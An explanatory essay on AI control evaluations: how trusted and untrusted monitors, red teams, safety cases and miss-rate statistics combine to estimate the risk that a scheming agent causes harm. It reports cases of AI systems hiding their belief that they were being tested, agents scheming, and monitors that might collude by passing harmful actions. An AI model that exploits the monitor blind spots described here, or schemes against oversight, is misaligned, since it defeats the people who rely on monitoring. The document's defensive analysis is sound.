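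One remedy is to have people do some of the work themselves. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes the benefit of intermittently returning control to the operator as well established. Developers could apply this to a monitor by giving reviewers some actions without its verdict. If some of these were actions the monitor hadn't flagged, reviewing them would also serve as a random audit. Developers could also plant a few harmful actions to measure how often reviewers miss one.

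Another remedy is to show people how the system reached its result. According to a set of NASA slides, more automation increases both the benefits when it works and the problems when it fails, and transparency can reduce those problems by helping people understand the situation. This depends on the explanation being right, but the weakest model in Mahmud's circuit tests wrongly explained most of the bugs it caught.

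A monitor can mislead a reviewer without any intent to deceive. Suppose an agent deletes a shared folder, and the monitor passes the case on with a note that the user had asked for old files to be cleared. The note is plausible but wrong, because the user meant a different folder. A busy reviewer may check only that the note makes sense, and not whether it is true. It would be safer for the reviewer to read the user's request and the agent's command, and make a decision, before seeing the monitor's explanation.

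### Monitors that read a model's internals

Some newer monitors examine a model's internal activity as well as its outputs. They use tools from interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that these monitors are becoming more important because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic already runs such monitors in production, but its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

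One such tool shows why caution is sensible. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one model to describe another model's activations in ordinary language, and a second to reconstruct the activations from that description. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, but does not directly reward them for being faithful. The descriptions still became more informative during training, and they helped Anthropic find cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers confirmed such findings with independent methods, which a reviewer handling hundreds of alarms may not have time to do.

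The tool's two parts also start as copies of the model being examined. If that model is untrusted, developers can't call the tool trusted just because it is used to produce explanations.

An unreliable tool can still be useful as an addition to the first stage, where a missed action is never checked again. Suppose an internals-based monitor catches half of the 10 harmful actions that the cheap monitor missed and flags 1% of the harmless actions that the cheap monitor passed. The second-stage monitor and the human would then each have about twice as much to review, and the human would see four or five more harmful actions. If the internals-based monitor were the only first stage and caught half of all harmful actions, 50 of the 100 would get through without further checks.

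## How control evaluations represent the trusted model

A control evaluation tests whether a set of safeguards would prevent harm if an untrusted model tried to cause it. As Shah and colleagues describe it, a group of people called a red team controls every untrusted model in the test and tries to get something harmful past the safeguards. The red team doesn't control the trusted monitor, which runs as it would in deployment while the evaluators record what it catches. Similarly, a company testing a building's security might hire people to play burglars but use its real alarm.

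The untrusted model is therefore an opponent that can choose its behaviour, while the trusted model is a fixed component whose behaviour the evaluators measure. If a is a strategy open to the red team and M is the monitor as built, the result is:

measured safety = minimum over a of P(no harm | a, M)

The minimum means that the result depends on the best strategy the red team finds. If the monitor is untrusted too, the red team also chooses the monitor's behaviour, m:

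measured safety = minimum over a and m of P(no harm | a, m)

The second figure can never be higher than the first, because the red team can always leave the monitor's behaviour unchanged. Suppose a monitor is the only safeguard and misses 10% of harmful actions whatever strategy the red team uses. Measured safety with this same monitor is 90% if the evaluation treats it as trusted and zero if it does not, because the red team would then make it pass every action.

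In *Extending control evaluations to non-scheming threats*, Clymer writes that developers treat trusted models "like reliable tools". Here "reliable" means predictable, not accurate.

### Three safety arguments

Developers can use control evaluations in a safety case, which is a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm in a particular setting. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, split the risk into three factors:

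P(scheming causes unacceptable harm) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(unacceptable harm | will scheme)

They then propose three main arguments, each of which tries to show that one of the factors is small.

| Argument | What developers try to show | Factor | Does it rely on a trusted model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability to scheme | The AI cannot do the reasoning that scheming requires | First | No |
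| Inability to do harm by scheming | The AI is too weak to cause unacceptable harm, even without safeguards | Third | No |
| Control | The safeguards would stop the AI even if it tried to cause harm | Third | Yes, if one of the safeguards is a trusted model |

Evidence that a model is aligned would lower the middle factor. Balesni and colleagues treat it only as supporting evidence, because researchers don't agree on how to make a strong argument from it.

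They illustrate the arguments with an invented company that wants an AI agent to build training datasets. The agent does well on tests of scheming reasoning, so the company can't argue that the agent is unable to scheme. In a simulation without safeguards, the agent causes harm in about half of its attempts, so the company can't argue that it is incapable of harm either. The company therefore relies on control and adds a weaker monitor, which it calls trusted because the monitor fails the scheming tests.

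The control argument for the strong agent therefore contains an inability argument for the weak monitor. The inability argument requires that the scheming tests measure what they are meant to measure and that the developers have elicited the monitor's full capabilities.

A sound inability argument, which shows that a model cannot scheme, largely deals with the risk of scheming when the model works alone. For a monitor, the same argument only justifies running it unaltered in the evaluation and taking the results at face value. In the invented example, the red team goes on to show that the monitor often misses subtle problems, and the company has to redesign its safeguards even though the monitor still counts as trusted.

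*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and check six claims about monitoring. One claim is that monitors cover all internal uses of AI, another is that they would detect an agent operating outside its developers' control, and a third is that they are trusted. Because trust and detection are separate claims, an evaluator could confirm that the monitors are trusted and still reject the claim that they would detect such an agent.

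### The monitor's mistakes already count

Developers plan for a hostile agent but treat the monitor as a fixed component. They don't have to assume that the monitor works, because the evaluation runs the real monitor, and every harmful action it misses lowers the measured safety. The evaluators don't need to know whether a miss came from sycophancy, leniency or plain error, provided that the test reproduces the conditions that cause it.

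Balesni and colleagues show how errors enter the result. By the last round of their example, the company has replaced the trusted monitor with a combination of an untrusted monitor and a tool that reads the agent's internals, but the arithmetic would be the same for a trusted one. The automatic checks miss 1% of harmful attempts, and human reviewers fail to recognise 0.5% of those they receive:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.005 ≈ 1.5%

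Half of the attempts that get through then fail because of the agent's own mistakes, leaving a risk of about 0.75% per attempt, which the invented company's judge accepts. If the automatic checks had missed 10% of attempts, the risk would have been about 5.2%, and the judge might well have refused the deployment because the monitor was too weak, without anyone questioning its loyalty.

The final halving is less secure than the rest because it relies on the agent making mistakes. If a better agent stopped making them, the risk would double to 1.5% with the same safeguards. Balesni and colleagues list the assumption that the agent's abilities will not rise significantly during deployment.

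Clymer also argues that a monitor's rare mistakes matter only if they coincide with the agent's misbehaviour. Otherwise the monitor will soon expose the misbehaviour, and developers can correct the agent or stop the deployment. This defence fails if the first attempt does irreversible damage, or if repeated attempts fall into the same blind spot.

### When deployment differs from the test

Counting the monitor's mistakes in a test is useful only if the monitor will make similar mistakes in deployment. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives three conditions for drawing conclusions about deployment from a test. The test must be large enough, its cases must represent those in deployment, and good results must extend beyond its particular cases. Kaur is writing about tests for harmful outputs, but the same conditions apply to a test that measures a monitor's miss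 rate.

The second condition is hard to meet because developers rarely have real examples of the harm they want to prevent. According to AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23% depending on how the researchers generated the test cases, and nobody yet knows how to show that such cases are representative.

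Deployment also gives rare faults more chances to appear. Suppose a monitor passes any action that contains a certain feature, and one action in 10,000 contains it. A test of 500 actions has a 95% chance of not including the feature, but an agent that takes a million actions will produce it about 100 times.

A test result also applies only to the set-up that was tested. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, treats a model as part of a configuration that includes its prompts, tools, permissions and safeguards. Under this method, developers record which configuration each piece of evidence came from, when it expires and what it depends on. When something changes, they discard only the evidence that depended on it. If a company rewrote its monitor's prompt, it would have to measure the miss rate again but could keep its records of how well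 human reviewers perform. Srivastava has not tested whether the method improves decisions, but something like it is clearly needed. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, asking a monitor to quote its evidence changed both of its error rates.

Updating the monitor could also invalidate its "trusted" label. The new version might miss fewer harmful actions but do well enough on tests of scheming ability that its developers could no longer rule out scheming. They would then have to repeat the evaluation with the red team in control of the monitor.

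The red team's live attempts also can't show how leniently a monitor judges its own work, because the untrusted model generates them. A monitor or editor that checks its own work needs a separate live test.

Testing one part of a monitoring system doesn't measure the whole system. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected it to make clear that the red team had tested only one key component of the monitoring system. Outside reviewers can help catch overstatement. METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed a 2025 pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 and thought some of the report's conclusions about the reliability of monitoring might be overconfident.

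Human reviewers are often the hardest part to represent. A red-team exercise may last a few days, during which the reviewers know that someone is trying to get past them. In deployment, they may go months without seeing a harmful action. Balesni and colleagues point out that a control argument therefore has to assume that reviewers stay vigilant. In their example, if reviewers missed 20% of the harmful attempts they received instead of 0.5%, the risk would rise from 0.75% to about 10%, with no change in the automatic checks.

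The monitor's reports also influence reviewers. An evaluation that counts only the monitor's flags would miss cases where a misleading explanation persuades a reviewer to dismiss a correct flag. To include those cases, evaluators need reviewers to read the monitor's actual reports under realistic time pressure and make the final decision.

### What a perfect test score proves

Even a perfectly representative test leaves some uncertainty, because it contains a limited number of cases. If a monitor's true miss rate is m, the chance that it misses nothing in n independent trials is (1 − m)^n. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, evaluators set this chance to 5% and solve for m:

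upper limit at 95% confidence = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 trials, the upper limit is 2.95%, so a monitor that missed nothing in 100 tests could still miss about 3% of harmful actions. For n trials, the limit is approximately 3/n. Kaur traces this kind of bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Harmful test cases, none missed | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
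| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |

The upper limit rises quickly once there are misses. With three misses in 100 trials, the observed miss rate is 3%, but the upper limit is about 7.6%.

Only harmful cases count towards n, and they must be independent. Suppose the 100 test cases consist of ten faults with ten versions of each, and a monitor that catches one version of a fault always catches the other nine. The test then contains only ten independent trials, and the upper limit is 26%.

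Kaur's method also shows how much a perfect score should change someone's mind. Imagine a developer who thinks it equally likely that a monitor misses 1% or 0.5% of harmful actions. After 100 tests without a miss, the odds of the higher rate change by this factor:

(0.99 / 0.995)^100 ≈ 0.60

The developer should now give the higher rate a probability of 38%, down from 50%. A small set of tests without a miss is weaker evidence when the error is rarer. Here, it would take 458 tests without a miss to reduce the odds tenfold.

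Published results don't always include enough information for these calculations. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which examines how AI developers report their tests, points out that a reported 0% does not establish zero failures unless the developer also gives the number of trials and the rounding rule. A "0% miss rate" could mean no misses in 20 trials, or four in 1,000, rounded down.

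### Sensitivity analysis

When figures are uncertain, developers can recalculate the result for a range of plausible values, which is called sensitivity analysis. For a system with two monitors, the main uncertainties are each monitor's miss rate and the correlation between their errors.

Suppose a harmful action gets through only if two monitors both miss it. The second monitor is known to miss 10% of harmful actions, but the first one's miss rate is uncertain. The table uses the false-agreement formula from Gorbett and colleagues to calculate how often both would miss. The last column gives the worst possible result when nobody has measured the correlation. This is the smaller of the two miss rates, because the two monitors can't both miss an action more often than the better one misses it. Srivastava credits such bounds to the mathematician Maurice Fréchet.

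| First monitor's miss rate | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.8% | 3% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 10% |

If the company can accept 1% of harmful actions getting through, it can use the table to decide what to investigate next. After 100 tests without a miss, the first monitor's miss rate could be as high as 3%. At that rate, the system meets the target only if the correlation is below about 0.14. The company could try to measure the correlation, which requires cases where the monitors fail. Or it could run 200 more tests on the first monitor. If there were still no misses, the upper limit on its miss rate would fall to 1%, and the system would meet the target whatever the correlation.

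Ignoring correlation between monitors' errors can make a system look far safer than it is. A commenter on Clymer's post suggests that if a monitor fails with probability 0.001, developers could add more to reduce that probability to, for example, 0.000001. Two such monitors would achieve this if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.1, the chance that both fail is about 0.0001, a hundred times higher.

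*SAGE* (2026), a proposed design for safeguards around generative AI, includes a formula for errors that affect every monitor at once. If a common cause defeats every layer in a share γ of cases, and the layers otherwise fail independently, then in the worst case:

share of harmful actions that get through = γ + (1 − γ) × (product of the layers' miss rates)

With γ = 0.5% and three monitors that each miss 10%, about 0.6% of harmful actions get through. Two more monitors lower this to just over 0.5%. Adding similar monitors can't bring the rate below γ, so developers would do better to look for why the monitors fail together.

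Sensitivity analysis needs a wide enough range of values. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, which is a reason to include pessimistic values. The range should also reflect the kinds of action the untrusted model might choose. A miss rate averaged over all kinds of action is too optimistic if the untrusted model mostly takes actions that the monitor tends to miss.

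### Harm let through and work lost

A monitor can make two kinds of innocent mistake. Misses let harm through, and false alarms delay or block useful work. Balesni and colleagues deliberately leave false alarms out of their calculation because a safety case only has to show that a system is safe, not that it is worth using. A monitor that blocked everything, or an editor that replaced every program with a blank file, would meet that standard perfectly.

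Developers need to know both drawbacks, and a single combined score can hide either one. The table compares two hypothetical monitors that each review a million actions, 100 of which are harmful.

| | Strict monitor | Lenient monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 2% | 18% |
| False alarm rate | 18% | 2% |
| Average of the two rates | 10% | 10% |
| Overall accuracy | 82% | 98% |
| Harmful actions let through | 2 | 18 |
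| Harmless actions blocked | about 180,000 | about 20,000 |

The monitors are equally good by average error rate. The lenient one has much higher overall accuracy because nearly all the actions are harmless, even though it lets through nine times as many harmful ones. The strict one does better on a pure safety score, which doesn't count its 160,000 extra interruptions.

Which monitor is better depends on how much damage each kind of error does. The strict monitor prevents 16 more harmful actions and blocks about 160,000 more harmless ones, so it is better if one harmful action does more damage than about 10,000 unnecessary blocks. That could easily be true if the agent can delete a customer database, but not if the worst it can do is misplace a draft. Developers who publish only a combined score make this choice for their readers, often without stating the weights.

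The trusted model's mistakes on safe code can also make the system less safe. Programmers who lose too much work to false alarms may persuade the company to switch the monitor off for some projects. An editor's unnecessary change can do harm directly, for example by removing a permission check from code that was safe. Evaluators who count such a change only as lost work will underestimate the danger.

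### If the monitor might be scheming after all

All these calculations assume that the monitor is not scheming, but the evidence for that can be weak. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses an inability argument from Google DeepMind. Researchers who weighed the evidence behind it found that the test results only weakly confirmed some of the stronger claims, including that the model lacked the basic situational awareness relevant to deployment.

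The assumption is also harder to defend for the monitors that companies now use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one frontier AI agent to monitor another, and monika_j and Hobbhahn note that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. Such monitors may be good at finding problems, but few could be considered too weak to scheme.

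One response is to average over the possibilities. Clymer mentions that developers could assign probabilities to different combinations of trusted and untrusted models. With a single monitor, the calculation is:

overall risk = q × (risk if the monitor is scheming) + (1 − q) × (risk if it is not)

Here q is the probability that the monitor is scheming. Suppose that 1% of harmful attempts succeed if the monitor is loyal. If it is scheming, 40% succeed, because other safeguards stop the rest. If q is 5%, the overall risk is about 3%. Two thirds of that comes from the possibility that the monitor is scheming, so eliminating a loyal monitor's mistakes would reduce the risk only to 2%.

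A control evaluation already assumes that the agent is trying to cause harm, so q must be the probability that the monitor is scheming *given that the agent is*. This may be much higher than the probability for the monitor considered alone. If both models come from the same company and had similar training, whatever made the agent scheme might have affected the monitor too. If q were 10% instead of 5%, the overall risk would be 4.9%.

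Nobody can measure q precisely, and Balesni and colleagues expect that any numerical probabilities produced by current methods would be badly calibrated. Developers can avoid committing to a number by running the evaluation both ways, once with the monitor as a fixed component and once with the red team in control of it. If the system is safe enough in both versions, the safety argument doesn't need the label. If it is safe enough only in the first, they can calculate how much doubt about the monitor they can afford:

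largest acceptable q = (acceptable risk − risk if loyal) / (risk if scheming − risk if loyal)

If the acceptable risk is 2%, this is 0.01 / 0.39, or about 2.6%. The developers would then have to argue that their evidence justifies more than 97% confidence that the monitor is not scheming.

The same arithmetic helps explain why a company might prefer a strong monitor that it can't fully trust. Suppose that 10% of harmful attempts succeed with a weak monitor that is certainly not scheming. The strong monitor in the example has a lower overall risk as long as the probability that it is scheming is below about 23%. But if it is scheming, 40% of harmful attempts would succeed instead of 10%.
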